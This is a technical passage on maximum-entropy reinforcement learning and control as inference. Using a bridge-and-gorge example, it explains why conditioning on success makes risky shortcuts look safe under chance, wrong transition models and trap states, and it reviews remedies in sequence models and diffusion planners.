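# Maximum-entropy and control-as-inference policies under chance, wrong transition models and trap states

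## Background: soft policies, control as inference and trap states

Reinforcement learning and optimal control study how to choose a series of actions when each action changes the situation for the next choice. Two closely related approaches bring probability into the choice. Maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) reinforcement learning rewards an agent both for results and for randomness in its actions. Control as inference assumes that everything went well and infers which actions probably led to that outcome. The appeal of these approaches is largely practical. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, lists a built-in way to explore, tools for inferring a person's goals from behaviour, and the many approximation methods that statisticians have developed for probabilistic models.

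Maximum-entropy and control-as-inference methods both produce "soft" policies, which favour good actions without ruling out worse ones. These policies can take shortcuts that a careful planner would avoid. This is most dangerous when outcomes depend on chance, the agent's model of the world is wrong, or mistakes cannot be undone.

### Decisions, chance and the bridge

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) defines its finite version by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities, rewards, and a horizon $T$ at which the process stops. A state contains everything about the present situation that bears on the future. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$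 in state $s$. The transitions are deterministic if, for every state and action, one next state has probability one. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number, and a cost is a negative reward.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows it traces out a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions, with probability

$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

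The agent chooses only the factors $\pi$, and the environment determines the rest. Whether a method respects this division will matter a good deal later.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. Many methods also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below one. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Levine also interprets discounting as a change to the environment that gives every action an extra chance $1-\gamma$ of ending in a state where nothing more happens and there is no reward. Both interpretations give the same values, so the formulas below omit $\gamma$.

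Now take an agent that has to get home and has two actions. The road gives a return of −3 for certain. The bridge is shorter and gives a return of 0 with probability $1-e$, but with probability $e$ the agent slips into a gorge, for a return of −20. (The exponential function appears below as exp, so $e$ always means the slip probability.) The expected return of the bridge is

$$(1-e)\cdot 0 + e\cdot(-20) = -20e.$$

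A risk-neutral agent compares only expected returns. It takes the bridge as long as $-20e > -3$, and switches to the road when $e$ exceeds 0.15. The bridge's expected return is $-1$ at $e = 0.05$ and $-6$ at $e = 0.30$. At exactly 0.15 the agent is indifferent, even though the road's return is never below $-3$ and the bridge's is $-20$ on three trips in twenty. Whether that indifference is sensible depends on one's attitude to risk. The threshold of 0.15 is a yardstick for judging the other policies, and a cautious person might well switch to the road at a lower $e$.

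The example resembles the earlier "drunken spider" in Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005). A spider walking home from a bar can cross a narrow bridge or go around a lake. It should take the bridge when sober, but go around the lake if each step may sway randomly to the left or right. Noise changes which route is best, as well as how carefully the spider must walk.

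### Trap states

The gorge is a trap state, meaning that once the agent enters it, no policy can regain the value that was available before. Home is not a trap state, although the agent also stays there, because the agent has completed its task when it arrives.

*TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on learning rewards from demonstrations, uses a stricter definition: every action in a trap state leads with probability one to another trap state, and no trap state is a goal state. Its example is a robot that pushes an object off a table and can no longer complete its task. The wider definition, in terms of value, also covers a robot that damages a wheel and can still finish the job, but slowly. *TW-CRL* also notes that real traps usually have no label and no negative reward of their own. The bridge example obscures this because its −20 stands in for a loss that, in many tasks, the agent would notice only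 by never succeeding.

Traps are also a problem for agents that learn by trial and error. An agent that can learn how slippery the bridge is ($e$) only by falling off cannot use what it learned unless it can start again. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that most known approaches with proven performance guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept a large number of fatal mistakes during training. It concludes that avoiding this problem requires prior knowledge about the environment.

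### The entropy bonus and the softmax policy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the actions in state $s$ it is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

It is zero when one action has probability one. With two actions it reaches its maximum, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, at even odds, and at odds of nine to one it is down to 0.33. MaxEnt reinforcement learning seeks the policy that maximizes

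$$J(\pi) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big],$$

where the temperature $\alpha > 0$ sets the weight of the bonus relative to reward. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the ordinary objective returns. A temperature means nothing apart from the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\alpha$. The objective is in wide use. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes how Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm from 2018, relies on the bonus to keep an agent exploring.

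The best policy under this objective has a closed form, the softmax:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\alpha}\Big), \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the soft value, the expected future reward plus entropy bonus from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward of action $a$ plus the soft value expected after it. When one action is better than the rest by much more than $\alpha$, $V(s)$ is close to the largest $Q(s,a)$, which is why people call the formula for $V$ a soft maximum.

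Suppose the bridge has $e = 0.20$, so that its expected return is −4, against −3 for the road, and set $\alpha = 1$. The softmax policy then takes the bridge 27% of the time. Its expected return is −3.27 and its entropy bonus is 0.58, which add up to a soft value of −2.69. Compared with always taking the road, the agent gives up 0.27 of expected return for 0.58 of bonus. This improves the soft objective but is a loss for anyone who cares only about getting home. The policy takes the bridge less than 1% of the time at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 45% of the time at $\alpha = 5$.

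### Success as evidence

Control as inference reaches a similar-looking policy from a different starting point. To each step, Levine adds a yes-or-no variable $O_t$, the optimality variable, where $O_t = 1$ means that the step was optimal, and sets

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t,a_t)).$$

With a temperature, the reward inside the exponential becomes $r/\alpha$. Nobody observes $O_t$. Rawat acknowledges that the formula is a modelling assumption, with the exponential chosen so that the result matches entropy-regularized learning. Since a probability cannot exceed one, the rewards must not be positive, but subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them ensures this. The rewards in the bridge example already meet this condition. A return of 0 gives a success probability of 1, a return of −3 gives about 0.05, and a return of −20 gives about two in a billion.

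The next step is to suppose that $O_t = 1$ at every step and apply Bayes' rule. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, the trajectory distribution conditioned on success is

$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T}=1) \;\propto\; p_{\text{env}}(\tau)\,\exp\big(R(\tau)\big),$$

where $\propto$ means "equal up to a constant factor", $R(\tau)$ is the return, and $p_{\text{env}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of every transition along the way. The factor $p_{\text{env}}(\tau)$ measures how readily the world produces the trajectory once the agent has picked its actions, and the exponential measures how well things went. The construction remains a common starting point for new algorithms: *FLAG* (2026), a MaxEnt training method, begins with it, adding a temperature and discounting.

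The exact posterior policy is the probability, under this distribution, of each action given the current state and success from then on, $p(a_t \mid s_t, O_{t:T}=1)$. The term "soft-optimal" covers both this policy and the softmax policy of MaxEnt learning, which causes confusion because the two solve different problems. Both start from a nominal model, which is the set of transition probabilities used to compute or train the policy. The exact posterior policy comes from conditioning on success and letting the inferred transitions change along with the actions. The fixed-transition MaxEnt policy, which is the softmax above, comes from changing only the action probabilities and keeping the transitions at their nominal values.

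The two policies agree when transitions are deterministic. When $e = 0$, the bridge never fails. Conditioning on success then gives the bridge a weight of $\exp(0) = 1$ and the road a weight of $\exp(-3) \approx 0.05$, so the bridge's probability is 1/1.05, or 95%. The softmax at $\alpha = 1$, with action values of 0 and −3, gives the same probability.

The entropy-regularized policy and the policy from optimality variables differ when outcomes depend on chance. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, works out the case of a single decision between two actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own probability and 0 otherwise. If one action always gives the reward and the other gives it half the time, Tolpin's formulas have the entropy-regularized policy choose the certain reward 62% of the time and the policy from optimality variables choose it 59% of the time. The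 difference is small, but the gamble is mild, with only one unit of reward between its best and worst outcomes. The policy from optimality variables chooses the gamble more often because it conditions on success. Levine describes the exact posterior's treatment of chance as optimistic and derives the fixed-transition policy as a correction to it.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues find that "planning as inference" refers to several different computations, including summing over all trajectories, finding the single most probable trajectory, and finding the best fixed list of actions. None of these corresponds exactly to planning when transitions are random. They conclude that the established versions are adequate only where chance plays a small part.

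These ideas have several origins. Control theorists had long known that one classical problem, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, is mathematically the same as estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements. *What is value* traces the trick of replacing reward with an auxiliary random variable to work by Cooper and by Shachter in the 1980s. In 2005 Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* showed that a logarithmic change of variable makes a class of continuous control problems linear, with noise playing the role of temperature. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), found a discrete counterpart in which the controller can actually rescale the transition probabilities, with a penalty that grows as they move further from the uncontrolled ones. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference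 problem*, then proved that solving such problems is identical to inference in a probabilistic model. Toussaint and Storkey had meanwhile treated general rewards by alternating between inference and policy improvement. Ziebart started from the prediction of human behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), modelled drivers' choice of routes, and Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), extended the principle to settings where information arrives step by step. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, connected these lines of work. They showed that repeated inference of the posterior policy optimizes a risk-sensitive objective instead of expected cost, and they pointed out that Todorov's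 method needs a controller that can change the transitions in any way required, which most agents cannot do.

### Chance, wrong models and the bonus itself

A soft policy may take a dangerous shortcut for any of three reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

One is chance when the agent's model of the world is correct. Suppose the agent knows the true slip probability, $e = 0.20$. The bridge is worth −4 and the road −3. If a method still prefers the bridge, and not because of a bonus for randomness, it is giving lucky outcomes too much weight. More data about the bridge would not help, because the agent's estimate of $e$ is already right.

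Another is transition mismatch, a difference between the nominal model and the transitions met in use. Suppose that the nominal model has $e = 0.05$, but the planks have since rotted and the true figure is 0.30. The agent expects to lose 1 by crossing but loses 6 on average, twice what it would lose by taking the road. An ordinary risk-neutral planner with the same model would also cross, so the soft objective need not be at fault. The size of the error is a poor guide to the damage. If the true figure were 0.14, the model would be off by a factor of nearly three, but crossing would still be the right choice. Mismatch hurts here only when the nominal and true probabilities are on opposite sides of 0.15. The trap makes it worse because the agent may get no evidence of the error until it has fallen into the gorge.

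The entropy bonus can do harm even when the model is perfect and the policy accounts for chance correctly. At $e = 0.20$ and $\alpha = 1$, the fixed-transition MaxEnt policy sends the agent over the bridge on 27% of trips and into the gorge on about one trip in nineteen, only because the objective rewards varied actions. The bonus also accumulates over long episodes, so the policy can favour a region with many available actions even if it doesn't lead to the goal.

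Random actions can also make a policy more cautious, as long as the agent takes its own randomness into account. Rawat describes the textbook case of cliff walking, where the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff and the agent occasionally moves at random. One learning rule, Q-learning, evaluates the path as if the random moves would stop, so it learns to walk along the edge, and the agent keeps falling off while it learns. Another, SARSA, evaluates the policy that the agent actually follows, including the random moves, and learns a path further from the edge.

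## How conditioning on success makes risky shortcuts look safe

Suppose the bridge fails half the time and the agent's model is correct. The bridge's expected return is then −10, against −3 for the road, but the exact posterior policy still takes the bridge on 91% of trips. The entropy bonus cannot explain this, because in a single choice it never makes a worse action more likely than a better one. The policy prefers the bridge because conditioning on success changes how chance outcomes are weighted.

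### Working backwards from success

To condition on success, the agent needs to know how likely success is from each point onwards. Levine computes these probabilities as "backward messages", one for each state and action and one for each state:

$$\beta_t(s,a) = p(O_{t:T}=1 \mid s_t=s, a_t=a), \qquad \beta_t(s) = p(O_{t:T}=1 \mid s_t=s).$$

The computation starts at the end. At the last step only one reward remains, so $\beta_T(s,a) = \exp(r(s,a))$. At an earlier step, the step itself has to be optimal, which has probability $\exp(r(s,a))$, and so does everything after it, which depends on where the agent lands. Averaging over the possible next states gives

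$$\beta_t(s,a) = \exp(r(s,a)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \beta_{t+1}(s').$$

The message for a state is the average of the messages for its actions, if all actions are equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then turns the messages into the exact posterior policy:

$$p(a \mid s, O_{t:T}=1) = \frac{\beta_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \beta_t(s,a')}.$$

Now take logarithms and write $Q(s,a) = \log \beta_t(s,a)$ and $V(s) = \log \beta_t(s)$. The average over actions becomes the soft maximum from the background section, apart from a constant that makes no difference when every state has the same number of actions. The recursion becomes

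$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log E_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[\exp V(s')\big].$$

An equation like this, which computes a value from the values one step later, is called a backup. The backup for the fixed-transition MaxEnt policy differs only in using the plain expectation $E[V(s')]$ instead of the logarithm of an expected exponential. With deterministic transitions there is only one next state, so the logarithm and the exponential cancel and the two backups agree. With random transitions, the exponential gives better outcomes extra weight, so the result exceeds the plain expectation whenever the possible next states differ in value. Levine points out that one very good outcome can dominate the backup even when other outcomes are likely and terrible.

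For the bridge at $e = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, nothing remains to be decided once the agent is at home or in the gorge. Home therefore has a message of 1, and the gorge has $\exp(-20)$, which is negligible. The two actions have

$$\beta(\text{bridge}) = 0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot \exp(-20) \approx 0.5, \qquad \beta(\text{road}) = \exp(-3) \approx 0.05.$$

The log values are −0.69 for the bridge and −3 for the road. An agent following this policy chooses the bridge with probability 0.5/0.55, or 91%, and averages −9.37 per trip. Choosing between the two routes by coin toss would average −6.5.

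The 91% is correct as an inference. If we know only that a trip was "optimal" in the model's sense, the agent most likely came over the bridge, because half of all crossings count as optimal and only one road trip in twenty does. But it is a mistake to use this answer as advice, because the −3 stood for a tedious walk and the model has converted it into a 95% chance of failure. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) take the conversion literally. They treat rewards as log-probabilities of events and ask the agent to make those events happen. If the road really did fail nineteen times in twenty, the bridge would be the right choice. They arrive at the same backup, warn that it is optimistic about random transitions, and derive a separate version for that case.

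### Paying for good luck

The backup has a second form that makes the optimism easier to see. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over next states, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(q, p) = \sum_{s'} q(s') \log \frac{q(s')}{p(s')}$$

measures how far $q$ departs from $p$. It is zero when the two agree and infinite when $q$ gives weight to something that $p$ rules out. The identity is

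$$\log E_p[\exp V] = \max_q \big\{ E_q[V] - \mathrm{KL}(q,p) \big\}.$$

To prove it, define $q^*(s') = p(s')\exp V(s') / E_p[\exp V]$. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives, for any $q$,

$$E_q[V] - \mathrm{KL}(q,p) = \log E_p[\exp V] - \mathrm{KL}(q,q^*).$$

The last term can only subtract, and it vanishes when $q = q^*$.

So the agent plans as if it could choose the transitions, losing one unit of return for each unit of divergence from the real ones. These imagined transitions follow $q^*$, which is also the distribution Bayes' rule gives for the next state after conditioning on success. Levine likewise argues that an agent with even a little influence over the dynamics would use it to remove the unlikely but very bad outcomes of risky actions.

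On the bridge, the imagined chance of slipping is

$$q^*(\text{gorge}) = \frac{0.5\exp(-20)}{0.5 + 0.5\exp(-20)} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9},$$

down from one in two. The price of turning a coin flip into a near-certainty is $\log 2$, or 0.69. In exchange, the expected return of crossing rises from −10 to almost 0. On these terms the bridge is a bargain.

By the same reasoning, the agent prefers the bridge as long as the penalty for removing the slip entirely, $-\log(1-e)$, is less than the road's penalty of 3. This is true when the chance of success, $1-e$, is above $\exp(-3)$, or about 5%. A risk-neutral agent would need a chance above 85%. At $e = 0.9$, crossing has an expected return of −18, but the exact posterior policy still crosses on 67% of trips.

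That condition does not depend on the depth of the gorge. If the penalty for falling rises from 20 to 2,000, the expected return of the bridge drops from −10 to −1,000, but its score changes only in the ninth decimal place. Even with a penalty of 5, the score is still −0.69. The score reflects the probability of slipping but hardly reflects the size of the loss, which is a problem around trap states because the size of the loss is what makes them dangerous.

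The penalties for assuming good luck add up over several steps. Suppose the bridge has ten planks, and each gives way with probability 0.1. An agent that takes the bridge gets across 35% of the time, for an expected return of −13. But the penalty for assuming that every plank holds is only $-10\log 0.9 \approx 1.05$, well below the road's penalty of 3, so the exact posterior policy chooses the bridge on 87% of trips. It would prefer the road only if the bridge had at least 29 planks.

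### Why a lower temperature makes it worse

With a temperature, the backup and its second form become

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \alpha \log E_p\big[\exp (V/\alpha)\big] = r(s,a) + \max_q \big\{ E_q[V] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(q,p) \big\}.$$

The temperature sets the penalty for changing the transitions, so lowering it lets the backup assume more good luck. As the temperature approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the backup takes the value of the best next state that has any chance of occurring. As the temperature grows, the penalty becomes prohibitive and the backup approaches the expected value of the next state.

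Designers can easily get this wrong, because a low temperature returns the fixed-transition MaxEnt policy to ordinary risk-neutral planning. Lowering the temperature to get a more decisive policy works there, but with the exact posterior it produces a policy that is both decisive and reckless. The table shows this for the bridge, with a true slip probability of 0.5 in the middle three columns.

| Temperature | Score of the bridge (road: −3) | Imagined chance of slipping | Probability of taking the bridge | Chance of success needed to prefer the bridge |
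|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.14 | practically 0 | over 99.9% | 0.00003% |
| 1 | −0.69 | 2 in a billion | 91% | 5% |
| 5 | −3.37 | 1.8% | 48% | 54% |
| 20 | −7.60 | 27% | 44% | 78% |
| 100 | −9.50 | 45% | 48% | 84% |

Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. In the last row, the score is close to the true −10 and the required chance of success is close to the risk-neutral 85%, but the agent still crosses on nearly half its trips because its actions are almost random. Because the temperature controls both the optimism about chance and the randomness of the actions, reducing the optimism makes the actions more random.

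Some researchers want the optimism. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same logarithm of an expected exponential on purpose, with the average taken over actions instead of next states. It identifies the formula as an "entropic risk measure", a standard way of expressing risk attitude, and recovers ordinary learning when the parameter that plays the role of $1/\alpha$ goes to zero. Being hopeful about what other agents will choose is at least conceivable as a strategy, since they may adapt. The planks of a bridge won't. (That the exact posterior policy is a limiting case of risk-seeking control needs a separate proof, which belongs with risk-sensitive objectives.)

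The order of exponentiating and averaging also matters. Optimality variables exponentiate each realized reward and then average, which is why they favoured the gamble in Tolpin's two-action example. Averaging first gives the bridge a weight of $\exp(-10)$ against $\exp(-3)$ for the road, so the agent crosses the bridge on fewer than one trip in a thousand. Tolpin gets this order by inferring whole policies instead of trajectories. Each policy's weight is the exponential of its expected return, and the transitions run only forwards, without conditioning. For a single choice, the fixed-transition correction gives the same probabilities.

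### Sequence models that copy lucky gambles

Conditioning on a goal can produce this kind of policy even without an explicit optimality variable. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the resulting bias towards trajectories that reach the goal by chance, even when the agent's own control makes reaching it unlikely.

Sequence models do this with data. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past trajectories and cannot try anything new. Return-conditioned methods train a model to predict the next action from the situation and from the return that the trajectory went on to earn. At the time of use, someone asks for a high return and the agent carries out the actions that the model predicts. The best-known example is Decision Transformer, from 2021. In effect the model learns

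$$p(a \mid s, R=z) \;\propto\; \pi_D(a \mid s)\; p(R=z \mid s,a),$$

where $\pi_D$ is the policy that produced the data and $z$ is the requested return. This is Bayes' rule again, with "the return was $z$" in place of "every step was optimal".

If such a model is trained on a record in which half the trips used each route, and is then conditioned on a return of 0, it picks the bridge every time because no road trip ever returned 0. It does so even at $e = 0.99$, as long as the record contains at least one safe crossing. The exact posterior at least gave the bridge less weight when a safe crossing was less likely. Here that probability has no effect on the choice, as was the case at zero temperature.

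Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated the failure in experiments. They suspected that it had gone unnoticed because the usual test tasks, such as simulated walking and Atari games, involve little or no chance. Their simplest task has three actions, which the recorded agent tried equally often. One always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles, one of which gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Of the trajectories that earned 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used this gamble. A model that copies these proportions averages $\tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1) \approx -0.17$, whereas always choosing the safe action would earn 1. Even infinite data would not change the proportions.

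The other two tasks are games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to put a piece in the rightmost column. The first player can always win by playing well, or can gamble on that failure by stacking pieces on the right. Half of the million steps of data came from a nearly optimal player and half from a player who only stacked on the right. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle where new tiles appear at random, the agent earned 1 for building a 128 tile. The five million steps of data came from a mixture of a random player and a trained expert. The table gives the average return of three methods: Decision Transformer; Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates expected values and errs on the low side; and ESPER, the remedy that Paster and colleagues propose. The highest possible expected return is 1 in every task.

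| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (at most 0.2 in the text) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The same paper gives two conflicting figures for Decision Transformer in Connect Four. The lower one, a win rate of about 60%, is perhaps more accurate, since a simpler network with the same return-conditioning scored 0.24. Both figures fall short of perfect play, with which the first player always wins. In 2048, training on all of the data instead of 5% did not improve the return-conditioned agent. This fits the diagnosis that the problem was conditioning on success, not a poor estimate of how often luck strikes.

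### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues prove a condition for when asking for an outcome is safe. Let $I(\tau)$ be whatever feature of the trajectory the model conditions on. An agent trained this way can reliably achieve $I(\tau) = z$ exactly when

$$p(s_t \mid \text{history}) = p(s_t \mid \text{history},\, I(\tau)=z),$$

where the history contains all earlier states and actions. Knowing that the trajectory had the feature must tell you nothing more about what chance did. In the terms used above, the imagined transitions must equal the real ones. A return of 0 fails the test, because every trip that returned 0 got across safely. "The agent took the bridge" passes, because half of those trips ended in the gorge, as they should.

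ESPER tries to group recorded trajectories by the agent's actions and not by luck. One network assigns the trajectories to clusters, and a second tries to predict each next state from the history and the cluster label. The first network is trained to make its labels useless for that prediction but useful for predicting the agent's actions. The method then averages the returns in each cluster and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on these averages instead of the individual returns. In the bridge example, this would ideally produce one cluster of crossings with an average return of −10 and one of road trips with an average of −3. The highest return a user could request would then be −3 instead of 0, and that request leads to the road.

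The experiments support both the theory and the method. On the gambling task, ESPER did worse when its labels leaked information about chance. On nine datasets of deterministic simulated locomotion, neither ESPER nor Decision Transformer was consistently ahead, so ESPER loses little where there is no chance. Its practical weaknesses are that it needs a decent model of the dynamics and that training two networks against each other can be unstable.

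Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, start from the same complaint. In their example, one action leads to a return of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise to nothing, and the other always returns 10. A model asked for 100 takes the first, which is worth 1 on average. Their method conditions on a learned summary $z$ of the future and requires that

$$\mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0,$$

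where MI, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The summary may reveal what the agent will do, but nothing about how chance will turn out. When the agent has to act, it draws many candidate summaries, estimates the expected return of each and conditions on the best.

The second constraint covers random rewards, which ESPER's clustering ignores. Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER still conditions on a return, even if an averaged one, and so can merge two different behaviours that have the same average. This happens in the bridge example at $e = 0.15$, where both routes are worth −3 and a request for −3 returns a mixture of them. The mixture does not lower expected return when there is only one decision, but in a longer task the agent could follow half of one plan and half of another. Yang and colleagues also found an error in ESPER's theory,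 an earlier version of which required independence given only the latest state and action. Paster and colleagues corrected the condition to use the whole history, although they report that the simpler version works well in practice.

In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang and colleagues tested their method on more kinds of randomness. On a two-armed bandit, a choice between two options with random payoffs, it came close to the best possible result at every setting, while return-conditioning did not favor either arm. On FrozenLake, a grid of ice where the agent can slip sideways, all methods did about equally well when the data came from a good player. As the data got worse, Yang and colleagues' method did better than the others, and with the worst data Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation. Their method also generally beat Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added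 noise, most clearly on the harder ones.

It guarantees that a summary's predicted return equals the agent's actual average return, but only if the transitions in the data match those in the environment, so it offers no protection against transition mismatch. Both remedies also aim at the expected return, so at $e = 0.14$ they would send the agent over the bridge if they worked perfectly.

### When imitating success is safe

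Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, considers a yes-or-no definition of success and a policy that imitates the actions on successful trajectories. Russo shows that if the imitation is exact, the new policy succeeds at least as often as the old one, in random environments as well as deterministic ones. The results from 2022 therefore don't mean that conditioning on success is a bad idea whenever chance is involved.

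The condition is that "success" must accurately reflect the return. One way to ensure this is to rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, then label each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the bridge example, getting home over the bridge becomes 1, the road 0.85 and the gorge 0. If an agent initially chooses its route by coin toss and $e = 0.5$, the bridge gets a weight of 0.5 and the road 0.85. An agent that imitates the successes then crosses the bridge on 37% of trips, and its average return improves from −6.5 to −5.6. After ten rounds, the probability of crossing is 0.5%. The exponential definition of success instead raised the same agent's probability of crossing from 50% to 91%, because it gives the road a weight of $\exp(-3) \approx 0.05$ rather than its rescaled return of 0.85.

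Russo also shows that, at every state, the relative improvement is at least the "action-influence", the variance of the success probabilities across the old policy's actions divided by the square of their mean. The policy therefore hardly improves when its actions have similar success probabilities. For two arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, one round closes only 1% of the gap between a random choice and the better arm. In the bandit of Yang and colleagues, with their parameter at 0.1, the better arm succeeds 90% of the time, but the recorded player chose it only 10% of the time. Return-conditioning raises the success rate from 0.18 to 0.5, which is far below the optimal 0.9 but still an improvement on the data.

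Conditioning on success starts to do real harm when the definition of success rewards volatility. Russo tests a common definition, "the return exceeded a threshold", on 100 arms with payoffs between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine have an average payoff of 0.5, with most payoffs close to 0 or 1, and the last reliably pays about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds work better than faithful labels, because only the reliable arm clears them nearly always. If the threshold is too high, the method begins to select volatile arms and performs worse than the random player who produced the data.

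We can roughly estimate the size of the effect by giving all ninety-nine volatile arms the same payoff distribution, from the middle of Russo's range. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable arm clears the threshold 92% of the time and a volatile arm 30%, so the reliable arm's share of the choices rises from 1% to 3%. Setting the threshold slightly too high reverses the result. At 0.99, the reliable arm clears it 1.5% of the time and a volatile arm 6%, so the reliable arm's share falls to about 0.2%.

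In theory, luck cannot make a risky choice look safe when transitions are deterministic. This is the case when a language model writes text, because the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word, which the system appends. Training on successful answers therefore copies choices that would succeed again, as Russo points out. This presumably no longer holds when the next state also depends on a response from outside the model, and Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks that involve chance.

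Opponents are another source of luck. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that a high return in a recorded game may only mean that the opponent played badly. An earlier fix, Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer, conditions on the return the agent would get against the strongest opponent. But those worst-case returns are accurate only if the transitions are deterministic, so the method corrects for weak opponents but not for random transitions.

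### Diffusion planners

Many newer offline methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data through many small corrections. A diffusion planner produces whole trajectories this way, and a second model, the guide, steers each correction towards trajectories with a high predicted return. *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Diffuser, an early planner of this type, is based directly on the control-as-inference model.

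The optimism can therefore carry over to a planner that generates states along with actions, because it also generates the outcomes of chance. Trained on a record of the bridge, it would produce some trips that end at home and others that end in the gorge, and a guide that favours high returns would steer it towards trips that end at home. The plan then explicitly includes the imagined transitions from stepping onto the bridge to arriving at home.

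*Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters* (2025) reports that learned diffusion models do not fully respect hard constraints, particularly after training on noisy data such as observations from a random environment. Its system generates a set of plans and carries out the one that a separate filter rates most viable. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) gives plans more weight the better they agree with a model of the dynamics. This should remove impossible plans, but a lucky crossing is possible. With exact probabilities, this kind of weighting would multiply the crossing's weight by 0.5, a penalty of $\log 2$ that the exact posterior already includes while still favoring the crossing.

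*Advantage-Guided Diffusion* replaces the return in the guide with the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the current policy's average. The stated purpose is to make planning less short-sighted, since a guide that sums rewards over a short plan can overestimate a trajectory's value. The change could also reduce the guide's preference for lucky outcomes. An advantage is an expectation over what happens next, so with accurate estimates the decision to cross would get the same low advantage whether or not that particular crossing succeeded.

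*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) addresses rare disasters directly. Its planner generates future states, and a separate network works out the actions that lead from one to the next. A third network, the critic, predicts the distribution of a plan's returns, not just the average. The critic's predictions can then steer the planner toward plans with a higher average return across their worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth, and the user can change this setting without retraining. On robot tasks with random penalties and on navigation through risky regions, Gong reports better average returns, better worst cases and fewer safety violations than earlier methods.

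Gong describes existing diffusion planners as risk-neutral. When the transitions themselves are random, these planners probably take more risk than that, for the reason given above. The same problem limits the remedy in *RS-Diffuser*, where a plan is a sequence of the next 32 states and so already fixes the outcome of every chance event over those steps. Recorded trips that match the plan "bridge, then home" all return 0, so the worst tenth look no worse than the rest. The critic can account for penalties that strike at random along a given path, as in the robot tasks, but it misses the risk of slipping into the gorge, because a trip that ends there matches a different plan.

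## Keeping the transition probabilities fixed during inference

The exact posterior policy is too optimistic because conditioning on success changes the transition probabilities the agent assumes as well as its actions. Levine corrects this by keeping the transition probabilities at their nominal values and changing only the action probabilities. For the bridge that fails half the time, this lowers the probability that the agent chooses to cross from 91% to about 0.1%.

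### Letting only the actions change

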